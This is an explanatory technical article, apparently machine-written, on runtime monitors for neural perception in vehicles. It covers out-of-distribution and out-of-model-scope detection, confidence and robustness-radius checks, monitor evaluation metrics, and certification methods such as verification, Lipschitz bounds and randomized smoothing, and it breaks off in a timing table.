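# Runtime robustness checks, out-of-distribution detectors and uncertainty monitors for neural perception

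## How a runtime monitor watches a perception network

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into information a machine can act on, such as which sign stands by the road, where a pedestrian is walking or where a runway lies. Cars, drones and robots depend on such networks because nobody has managed to write explicit rules for these tasks. The networks make mistakes that nobody can list in advance. A runtime monitor is a component that watches a deployed network and raises an alarm when the rest of the system should not rely on a prediction.

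The monitor has to work without knowing the correct answer. During testing, engineers compare each prediction with a person's label for the image. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) points out that there are no such labels on the road. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) concludes that a monitor cannot detect a perception error directly and needs indirect evidence, such as a second sensor, physical plausibility, consistency over time, or the inner workings of the network.

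### From camera image to prediction

Edge-TSR, a traffic-sign classifier that Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) built in *Beyond Benchmarks*, shows the parts of a perception system. It runs on a small computer on a car's dashboard. A first network, the detector, finds the regions of the camera frame that contain signs. The software cuts out each region with a margin around it, resizes the crop to a fixed size and passes it to a second network, the classifier, which assigns it to one of 41 kinds of sign.

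The classifier consists of layers of many small units. In the simplest design, each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels of the training images, and the weights then stay fixed. Early layers respond to raw visual detail, and later layers respond to something closer to the meaning of the image. The values that a chosen inner layer computes for an input are its feature vector. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller classifier on German signs. One of its late layers has 256 units, so the feature vector there is a list of 256 numbers. The final layer converts that list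 into 43 class scores, one for each kind of sign.

Raw class scores can be any numbers. A function called softmax turns them into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw score of class i and n is the number of classes. With three classes and raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the highest value, and many systems treat that value as the network's confidence.

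Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is where the predicted class changes. For example, the classifier may output "limit 30" on one side and "limit 80" on the other, with the two scores tied on the boundary itself. A near-boundary input lies so close to the boundary that a small change in the image could alter the prediction. A novel input is unlike the training data and may be near the boundary or far from it.

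Softmax values always add up to 1, so they cannot show that none of the classes fits. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and fed one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these, the network returned a digit with a softmax value between 0.95 and 1. Edge-TSR has the same weakness. It found and correctly classified 75% of the signs in video of dense night-time city traffic, but only 37% in video of signs that had unfamiliar designs or belonged to none of the 41 classes. Mishra and colleagues identify confident misclassification of unknown signs as the main failure in the second test.

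### Where a monitor can read

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by whether they use the network's input, internal representation or output. It represents the network as two consecutive blocks. The first turns the input x into an internal representation z, and the second turns z into the output y. A monitor runs beside the network and can use x, z, y or a combination. The survey covers only monitors that leave the network unchanged, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it and it keeps any certification it already has.

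A monitor that reads inputs examines the image before or while the network processes it. Such monitors catch obvious anomalies, such as a frame washed out by glare, but struggle with subtler ones. They are also largely independent of the network. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) consider this convenient for engineering but also a drawback, because a particular network can get an image wrong even when the image looks ordinary. Reading the inner layers brings the monitor closer to the network's own processing but often takes more computation, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on which layer to read. Outputs are the easiest to read, but they carry the least detail and inherit the overconfidence just described.

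The division is useful, but some methods fit more than one category. Schotschneider and colleagues list a monitor of the robustness radius under inputs. This radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input that receives a different prediction. Ferreira and colleagues use the outputs category for a closely related test of whether the prediction stays the same after small changes to the image. Both placements are defensible, since the test needs the input and the network's response to nearby inputs.

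The main kinds of monitor are these:

- A robustness check tests whether an input's robustness radius, certified or estimated, exceeds a set value.
- An activation-pattern monitor stores which inner values occurred in training and flags patterns outside that set.
- A density-based detector scores an input by how probable it, or its feature vector, is under a model fitted to training data.
- A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty.
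- Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with random units switched off and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.
- A confidence monitor uses the class scores themselves and rejects predictions whose highest score is low.
- A consistency monitor looks for implausible outputs, such as a sign whose label flips from one frame to the next.
- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the vehicle is in the circumstances it was designed for.

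Monitors can also be classified by what they are meant to detect. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes violations of the operating conditions; out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not come from the distribution that produced the training data; and out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, on which the particular network is wrong. The paper reserves the term "OOD monitor" for monitors that use only the input and its context. An anomaly in the network's inner layers may come from a strange image or from the network mishandling a normal one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. Under this scheme, most of what the literature calls OOD detection is OMS detection, so the label on a product or paper is a poor guide to what the monitor reads.

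### From score to alarm

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold, which may be an upper or a lower limit. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the score is the highest softmax value, after a rescaling that makes the network less overconfident, and the monitor raises an alarm when it falls below 0.6. Dario and colleagues measure properties such as the brightness of the image and raise an alarm when one of them lies in the extreme 1% or so of its range in training. In the German sign reader, the monitor runs a statistical test that compares the colours of the image with those of training images of the predicted class, and raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.01. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also interrupts more correct predictions.

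The response to a flagged output depends on the vehicle. The mildest is to discard the output and wait for the next frame, which is often acceptable because a sign stays in view for a while. Edge-TSR already pools frames this way, fixing a label once at least three of the last five classified frames agree on it with enough confidence. This suppresses flicker but does not catch a sign that the classifier misreads the same way every time.

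Stronger responses change how the vehicle drives. Arshadizadeh and colleagues simulated a platoon, a line of vehicles following a leader at close range, and defined six system states, with actions ranging from normal operation through cautious driving and deceleration to hard braking, and a separate fallback mode for unreliable perception. Rahman and colleagues mention handing control to a human operator or to a less capable but safer system. Ferreira and colleagues add switching to a backup sensor. They warn that the two most common reactions carry risks, since a human driver may take over too slowly and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway.

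All of these have limited time to work. In the road trial of Edge-TSR, the car travelled about 4 metres between detections at its top speed of 71 km/h. A typical sign was visible for 40 to 60 metres, so a monitor that waited for five suspicious readings before acting would use up about 16 of those metres between the first reading and the last.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing an error. The false alarm rate is the share of correctly handled inputs on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of the network's errors on which it raises none. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, connect the false alarm rate to availability, the system's ability to do its job, and the miss rate to safety.

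An invented example with ten signs shows the arithmetic. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest class score is below 0.6.

| Input | Sign in the image | Prediction | Highest score | Correct? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit 30 | Limit 30 | 0.99 | yes | no |
| 2 | Stop | Stop | 0.97 | yes | no |
| 3 | Toll booth (not among the classes) | Limit 50 | 0.96 | no | no |
| 4 | Give way | Give way | 0.93 | yes | no |
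| 5 | No entry | No entry | 0.88 | yes | no |
| 6 | Limit 30 | Limit 80 | 0.74 | no | no |
| 7 | Limit 50 | Limit 50 | 0.71 | yes | no |
| 8 | Limit 60 | Limit 80 | 0.55 | no | yes |
| 9 | Pedestrian crossing | Pedestrian crossing | 0.52 | yes | yes |
| 10 | Pedestrian crossing | School crossing | 0.41 | no | yes |

The classifier is right on six inputs, and one of these (input 9) sets off an alarm, so the false alarm rate is 1/6, or 17%. It is wrong on four, and two of these (inputs 3 and 6) pass without an alarm, so the miss rate is 2/4, or 50%.

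Neither rate reflects how much an error matters. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades misread signs by severity: mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign poses no safety risk, while reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 may lead to a serious accident. The monitor in the table catches the harmless mistake and misses the dangerous one, but the miss rate gives both mistakes the same weight.

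A monitor with respectable error rates per image can also perform poorly over a whole drive. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake that stopped it whenever a monitor raised an alarm. Their figures work out at a miss rate of about 24% and a false alarm rate of about 9% per image. Over 53 simulated drives, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents. It also reduced the car's availability by 80%, because a single alarm was enough to end a drive.

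The two rates depend on the threshold, so researchers also use measures that do not require choosing one. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad input as worse than a random good one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. The wrong prediction has the lower score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

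A more practical measure is the false alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of correct predictions the system loses when the monitor has to catch 95% of the wrong ones. With only four errors, the monitor has to catch all four, so the threshold must rise to just above 0.96. Four of the six correct predictions then set off alarms, a rate of 67%.

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the inputs a monitor accepts (risk) against the share of inputs it accepts (coverage). At a threshold of 0.6, the monitor in the table accepts seven of the ten inputs, and the classifier gets two of those seven wrong, so coverage is 70% and risk is 29%. Without a monitor, risk would be 40%. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here it is about 0.25, while a score that ranked every error last would reach 0.11. *Average of Pruning*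 (2023) also lists the excess AURC, which is the difference between these two values. It corrects for the classifier's own error rate, since a classifier with many errors has a high AURC even with a perfect monitor.

Published figures need careful reading because papers differ on which class they call "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats familiar images as positive. Its "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is therefore a miss rate, the share of novel images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats novel images as positive, so the same phrase there means the false alarm rate when the detector flags 95% of novel images. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines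 the figure in the first way but then describes it as a propensity for false alarms. If the correct predictions in the table stand in for familiar images and the errors for novel ones, the same scores give 75% under the first convention and 67% under the second.

Papers also differ on what makes an input bad. Studies of OOD detection count every novel input as bad, and studies of error detection count every misclassified one. Only the toll-booth sign in the table is novel, so under the OOD definition the limit of 30 that the network read as 80 is a good input that the monitor should let through. The same monitor's AUROC on the same ten images then drops from 0.71 to 0.22.

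## Telling inputs near a decision boundary from novel inputs

A prediction can be unreliable because the input lies close to a decision boundary, or because the training data contained nothing like it. The distinction is older than deep learning. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys classifiers that may decline to answer, an idea that goes back to 1970, and calls the two reasons for declining ambiguity and novelty. More training data reduces novelty but may not reduce ambiguity, because where two classes overlap, new examples overlap too. A novelty test can run without the classifier, since it only compares the input with the training set, but an ambiguity test has to use the classifier.

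### Two separate properties

The robustness radius of an input x is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

r(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

Here f(x) is the predicted class, δ is a change to the input and ‖δ‖ is the size of that change. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) both measure size as the largest change to any single pixel. Straight-line distance is another common choice. Exact radii take too long to compute for large networks, so robustness checks use estimates or certificates, which are proven lower bounds on the radius.

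The formula for the radius uses only the input and the current network, not the correct label or the training data.

Novelty depends on the training data, not on the decision boundary. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a novel input as one that falls where there was little or no training data. To test for this, an engineer has to choose a measure of how much an input differs from the training data, such as its distance to the nearest training example, and a cutoff.

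### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier sorts points (x₁, x₂), rather than images, into two equally common classes. The left-hand class is centred at (−1.5, 0) and the right-hand class at (1.5, 0), and both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each direction. The best decision boundary is the line x₁ = 0, so a point's robustness radius is its distance from that line. The radius test raises an alarm when this distance is below 0.5, and the novelty test raises one when the distance to the nearest class centre exceeds 3.

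| Input | Robustness radius | Distance to nearest centre | Confidence | Radius alarm? | Novelty alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.99 | no | no |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.65 | yes | no |
| (6, 8) | 6 | 9.2 | 1.00 | no | yes |
| (0.2, 8) | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.65 | yes | yes |

The four points cover all four combinations of results, so the result of one test does not determine the result of the other. Moving a point straight up makes it more novel but does not change its radius.

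The confidence column shows the probability that an ideal classifier assigns to its predicted class, which is 1/(1 + exp(−3r)) for a point with radius r. This depends only on the radius, so a confidence monitor with a threshold of 0.82 would raise the same alarms as the radius test. Confidence would be higher at (6, 8), a point unlike anything in training, than at the centre of a class.

Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of novelty in photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined classifiers for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these photographs contain objects from several classes. The classifiers were unusually uncertain about them, although they come from the same source as the training images, and scores based on uncertainty could barely separate them from images of unknown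 classes (AUROC about 0.6). The classifiers were also as confident on novel pictures of striped textures as on familiar images, and the scores did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

Li and colleagues attribute both results to a confusion between which known label is right and whether the input comes from the training distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

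### Familiar errors far from the boundary

Some wrong predictions trigger neither test. In the example, the classifier mislabels the points that fall on the other class's side of the line, about 6.7% of all points. The radius test catches the errors within 0.5 of the line, about 66% of the total, but also wrongly flags about 9.8% of correct predictions. The errors it misses make up 2.3% of all points. They lie farther past the line, where they look like ordinary members of the wrong class, so the novelty test catches only about 0.4% of them.

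Widening the radius threshold from 0.5 to 1 would catch 91% of errors but raise false alarms to 26%. No monitor that uses only x₁ and x₂ can improve on this trade-off, because the chance of an error falls steadily with distance from the line. Even at (−1.5, 0), the centre of the left-hand class, about 1.1% of points belong to the right-hand class. These points have the same position as correctly classified ones, so a monitor can catch them only by rejecting the correctly classified points too.

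An image carries more information than two coordinates, and a better network or a second sensor may avoid some errors of this kind, but they still occur, even on the most familiar inputs, the images a network was trained on. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. The network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

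Radius measurements also fail to separate all wrong predictions from correct ones. In one of the networks that Yan and Weng tested, the median radius was about five times as large for correct predictions as for wrong ones, but the AUROC was only 0.83. This means that if one correct and one wrong prediction are picked at random, the wrong one has the larger radius about one time in six. Liu and colleagues set a threshold on certified radii for a network that reads handwritten digits, which rejected 75% of the natural errors and 3% of the correct predictions.

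### Confidence and stability far from the training data

Real networks can treat distant inputs much as the example treats (6, 8). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within one region, each raw class score is a linear function of the input:

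zᵢ = vᵢ · x + aᵢ

The weights vᵢ and the offset aᵢ are constant inside the region. Multiplying an input x by an ever larger factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there. The gap between the highest score and each of the others then grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so its highest value approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction unless two classes have identical weights in the final region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

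The same geometry makes the prediction stable. For almost every direction, the distances to the nearest tie between scores and to the edge of the region both grow with α, so the robustness radius grows too. In the two-dimensional example, doubling (6, 8) to (12, 16) doubles the radius from 6 to 12.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying random noise by larger and larger factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But when they forced the enlarged noise back into the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of these inputs.

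Rescaling the softmax does not remove the effect, because it comes from the linear scores. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, an older design whose units respond to how close the input is to stored examples. Far from all the examples, every score in a radial basis function network approaches zero, so the classes receive nearly equal probabilities.

Results for less artificial inputs are less worrying. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied shifts such as added noise and drawings in place of photographs, across eight datasets. As inputs moved further from the training data, predictions tended to drift towards one constant answer, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is roughly the class frequencies in the training data,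 so confidence falls. They propose that this happens because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, which leaves the network's fixed offsets to determine the output.

The two findings are compatible, since enlarging an input without limit is very different from replacing a photograph with a drawing. The drift is also only a tendency, so although low confidence is some evidence that an input is novel, high confidence is weak evidence that it is familiar. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which it could not label correctly. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the confidence-type scores that Li and colleagues compared also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

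*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a robustness certificate shows that a network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. A large certified radius can even be a fault, because a change within it may alter what the image shows without changing the network's answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) redrew digits by hand within the radius certified for one network, and the network's answers then matched people's labels only 12% of the time.

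Training a network to be more stable does not make its errors easier to find. Yan and Weng applied adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small harmful changes to its input. The median radius rose from 8.9 to 33.4 for correct predictions and from 1.7 to 4.9 for wrong ones (in ten-thousandths of the pixel scale), while the AUROC stayed at about 0.83. A threshold of 2 would have caught more than half of the errors before the training but fewer than half afterwards, so anyone who retrains a network this way has to reset the threshold.

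### Where "out of distribution" begins

A robustness radius has an exact definition. Novelty becomes exact only after someone has chosen a measure and a cutoff, and the more common term "out of distribution" has the same difficulty. Guérin and colleagues illustrate it by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
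| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

This series has no clear point at which the images leave the training distribution. Images at a factor of 2 look different, but the network still gets four out of five right.

Researchers usually treat unmodified test images as in-distribution, but this convention is open to question. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never lie geometrically between the training images, so a network must extrapolate even to ordinary test data. On a strict reading, only the training images are certainly in-distribution.

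*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can produce the same inputs. The two-dimensional example has this property. About 1.1% of the points of each class lie more than 3 from their own centre, although they come from the same distribution as the training data. A larger cutoff would flag fewer of these points but miss more novel inputs.

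A set of images can be defined as OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. The images at brightness factor 2, for example, are OOD with a threshold of 0.9 but not with one of 0.8. Guérin and colleagues point out that this definition is unambiguous once the threshold is fixed, but that it applies to a set of images for a given network. It can't be used to classify a single frame, as a runtime monitor must.

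### Errors of a particular network as the target

Guérin and colleagues propose to drop the question of distribution and judge monitors by whether they detect the network's errors. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω(x) is the correct label. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection means raising an alarm on exactly the inputs outside D_f. Retraining the network changes its scope and therefore the ideal OMS monitor, but not the ideal OOD monitor, which depends only on the training distribution.

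The two targets differ where the network generalises beyond its training data. The CIFAR-10 network still recognises one of the cats at the highest brightness, so an OOD monitor that rejects this image raises a false alarm. The proportion of false alarms depends on the size of the shift. Rejecting every image at brightness factor 2 discards about 80 correct predictions for every 20 wrong ones, whereas at factor 4 it discards 38 correct predictions for every 62 wrong ones.

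They also differ on errors within the training distribution. The same network misclassifies an unaltered picture of a frog, and an ideal OOD detector accepts the picture because nothing about it is unusual. In most of Guérin and colleagues' tests with new classes, even an ideal OOD detector would have missed more than 7% of the network's errors.

Averly and Chao (2023) independently arrived at the same target in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They use it to explain a disagreement over covariate shift, a change in appearance that leaves the correct labels unchanged. Some researchers want a detector to reject all shifted images, and others want it to accept them all. The first policy would be right for a network that fails on every shifted image, and the second for one that fails on none. Real networks fail on some shifted images but not others, so which ones a detector should reject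 depends on the network.

Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection is a standard for judging monitors, not a method for building them. Under this standard, a lucky correct prediction counts the same as any other correct prediction. At brightness factor 4, the network is wrong on 62% of images, and an engineer may reasonably want an alarm on every image at that brightness. But alarms on the 38% that the network gets right would count against the monitor. A separate check of operating conditions is therefore still useful for a vehicle that must not operate outside its tested conditions, whatever the monitor's OMS score.

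### New classes, covariate shift and adversarial examples

Three kinds of difficult input recur in studies of monitors. They occupy different places with respect to novelty, the decision boundary and the network's scope:

| Input | Similarity to training data | Distance from the boundary | Within the network's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | low, or moderate if it resembles a known class | any | never |
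| Covariate shift | falls as the shift grows | any | if the prediction is still correct |
| Adversarial example | very close, pixel by pixel | tiny after the most economical attacks, larger after others | no |

A network cannot correctly classify an object for which it has no label, so the monitor should raise an alarm for new classes under both OOD and OMS detection. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, separate near cases, which resemble a known class, from far ones. An unfamiliar speed-limit sign would be a near case, and an animal on the road would be a far one. The radius offers no general protection against new classes. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude inputs that belong to none of the classes when they compare the radii of correct and wrong predictions, so their results do not cover this case.

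Under covariate shift, the share of inputs flagged as novel can be a poor guide to the error rate. Suppose the whole right-hand class in the two-dimensional example moves up by 5. Nearly all its points now count as novel, but the classifier is as accurate as before because the move is parallel to the boundary. If the class instead moves left by 1, toward the boundary, its error rate rises from 6.7% to 31%, while fewer than 1% of its points count as novel. The effect on accuracy depends on the direction of the shift relative to the boundary, which distance from the training data does not measure.

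Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that the network misclassifies them, are harder to place. Hendrickx and colleagues list them among the causes of novelty, while Karunanayake and colleagues put them closer to the training data than any other kind of shift. Karunanayake and colleagues are right about distance in pixels. *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020) found that adversarial examples on a version of CIFAR-10 were much closer to training images than images of an unseen class were. Hein and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views: an adversarial example typically lies just outside the set of natural images, so it is unusual in kind even though the distance is small.

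An adversarial image's distance from the decision boundary depends on the attack. An attack that seeks the smallest successful change stops just across the boundary, and Liu and colleagues found very small radii after such attacks. A cruder attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Doubling that amount pushed the images further past the boundary and gave them larger radii. On a CIFAR-10 network with only 74% accuracy, the radii after the cruder attack were almost indistinguishable from those of correctly classified images.

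Confidence is even less useful for detecting adversarial inputs. Kang and colleagues report that these inputs are an exception to the tendency for predictions to become more cautious. When Hein and colleagues let an attack change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, the average confidence of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.95 on the original images to 1.00 on the altered ones.

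## Checking the robustness of each prediction

The hard part of a robustness check is finding the input's robustness radius before the next camera frame arrives. The four main methods are verification, Lipschitz certificates, randomized smoothing and gradient-based estimates. The first three can produce certificates, though those from randomized smoothing hold only with high probability, and gradient-based estimates prove nothing. All four methods concern changes to a classifier's input. Changes to the network itself, and the boxes that object detectors draw, need other definitions of robustness.

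### Verification with bisection

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input x and a distance ε, and tries to prove that every input within ε of x receives the same prediction. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes returns "unknown" even though the prediction is stable.

Bisection turns these answers into a radius. Liu and colleagues start with the range from 0 to 0.256 and test the midpoint, 0.128. If the verifier proves stability there, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. It stops once the range is narrower than 0.001, after about nine calls, and returns the lower end. This value is within 0.001 of the exact radius if the verifier is complete, but only a certified lower bound if it is incomplete. A monitor with a fixed threshold doesn't need the radius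 itself, so a single call at that threshold is enough.

Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, and the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with the number of units. Incomplete verifiers avoid this by passing the whole neighbourhood of x through the network at once and keeping an outer estimate of the values each unit can take.

A verifier's estimate of the robustness radius can be well below the true value, as in the following toy network. Suppose the input is x = 1, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both compute ReLU(x), and the predicted class leads its rival by 2h₁ − h₂. For positive x this lead equals x, so the true radius is 1. A simple verifier stores only a range for each unit, so for a neighbourhood of size r it has to allow for h₁ = 1 − r and h₂ = 1 + r at the same time, although the two units are always equal. It can prove that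 the lead stays positive only if 2(1 − r) − (1 + r) > 0, which means r < 1/3. Better verifiers track some of the links between units. On the smallest network of Liu and colleagues, the nonzero certified radii ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact radius.

### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's scores can change: moving the input by a distance d changes the list of scores by at most L × d. If L is known, a single forward pass gives a certificate. For Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the formula is:

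C(x) = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The factor √2 appears because a change in the input can lower the highest score and raise another score at the same time. A change in the scores with Euclidean norm 1 narrows the gap between these two the most when it moves each by 1/√2 in opposite directions, which reduces the gap by √2.

For a network with L = 1, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 give a certificate of 2/1.414 = 1.41. Scores of 4, 3.8 and 1 give 0.2/1.414 = 0.14, even though the predicted class and its score are the same.

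It is hard to find an L that is both small and correct. Engineers usually multiply the spectral norms of the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so it does not increase the product. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a bound of more than ten million for a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network. With that bound, even a lead of 10 would certify a radius of less than a millionth.

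Useful certificates therefore require networks trained to have a small L. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The conventional network had a lead of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The other, built so that L = 1, had a certified radius of 0.24. The approach doesn't suit every architecture. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

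### Networks with a "not robust" output

Leino and colleagues built the check into the classifier. The engineer chooses a radius ε, and the network gets one more output with the score

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) ε ]

Here j is the predicted class, yᵢ is the score of class i, and Kᵢ limits how fast that score can change. The formula assumes the worst case within ε, in which the predicted class's score falls as far as possible and a rival's rises as far as possible. If y⊥ exceeds the predicted class's score, the network outputs "not robust". Any other output is certified robust within a radius of at least ε.

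"Not robust" is never the right label during training, so training favours large leads and small Lipschitz constants. On CIFAR-10, the bound on the constant fell to about 16. The engineer computes this bound once, after training, so certifying a new image takes almost no more computation than classifying it.

The price is a high rejection rate on difficult tasks. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, report results for a radius of 0.141, from which the two error rates of the monitor follow:

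| Images | Accuracy without the check | Share rejected | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images, 10 classes) | 86% | 20% | 13% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 47% | 64% | 41% | 15% |

Some rejected images fit more than one label. The EuroSAT network rejected 39% of the images labelled "highway", many of which also show fields or rivers. Leino and Fredrikson therefore trained networks that may certify a set of up to three labels instead of one. This reduced the share of rejected EuroSAT images from 20% to 7%. In another version, the designer specifies which labels may share a set. For example, a sign reader could treat pedestrian and school crossings as interchangeable but still have to distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80.

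### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common predictions under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.32, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.58.

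The method works with any classifier because it uses only its predictions. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the network's prediction on the original image, so the vehicle has to act on the vote.

It also takes a lot of computation, because it has to estimate the probabilities from samples. Suppose all the noisy copies receive the same prediction. With 100 copies, one can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.37 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the bound on p₁ rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 0.95. According to Leino and Fredrikson, a conclusive certificate requires hundreds of thousands of samples.

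### Gradient-based estimates

Yan and Weng estimate the radius by looking for a small change that alters the prediction. Their first method, RR-BS, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, using the predicted class as the label. The sign of the gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it hurts the prediction more.
2. Move every pixel by the same small amount in its harmful direction, and keep doubling the amount until the prediction changes.
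3. Bisect between the last amount that left the prediction unchanged and the first that altered it.

This takes one backward pass and 25 forward passes. The result is an upper limit on the radius, because a change of that size alters the prediction, but a smaller change in another direction might too.

RR-Fast replaces the search with a straight-line forecast:

1. Find the harmful direction as before.
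2. Compute the scores for the original input and for the input moved by 0.01 in that direction.
3. For each rival class, divide its gap to the predicted class by the rate at which the gap is closing. The smallest positive result is the estimate.

For example, suppose the step changes the scores from 4, 2 and 1 to 3.9, 2.1 and 1.25. The gap between the first and second scores starts at 2 and shrinks at a rate of 20, so it would reach zero at a distance of 0.1. The gap between the first and third starts at 3 and shrinks at a rate of 35, so it would reach zero at 0.086. The estimate is the smaller distance, 0.086. It may be too high or too low because scores do not change linearly. RR-Fast needs one backward and two forward passes.

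The published timings come from different networks and machines, but the differences are large enough to matter:

| Method | Network | Average time per image | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verification, one call | digits, 100 units | 11 s | desktop processor | Liu and colleagues |
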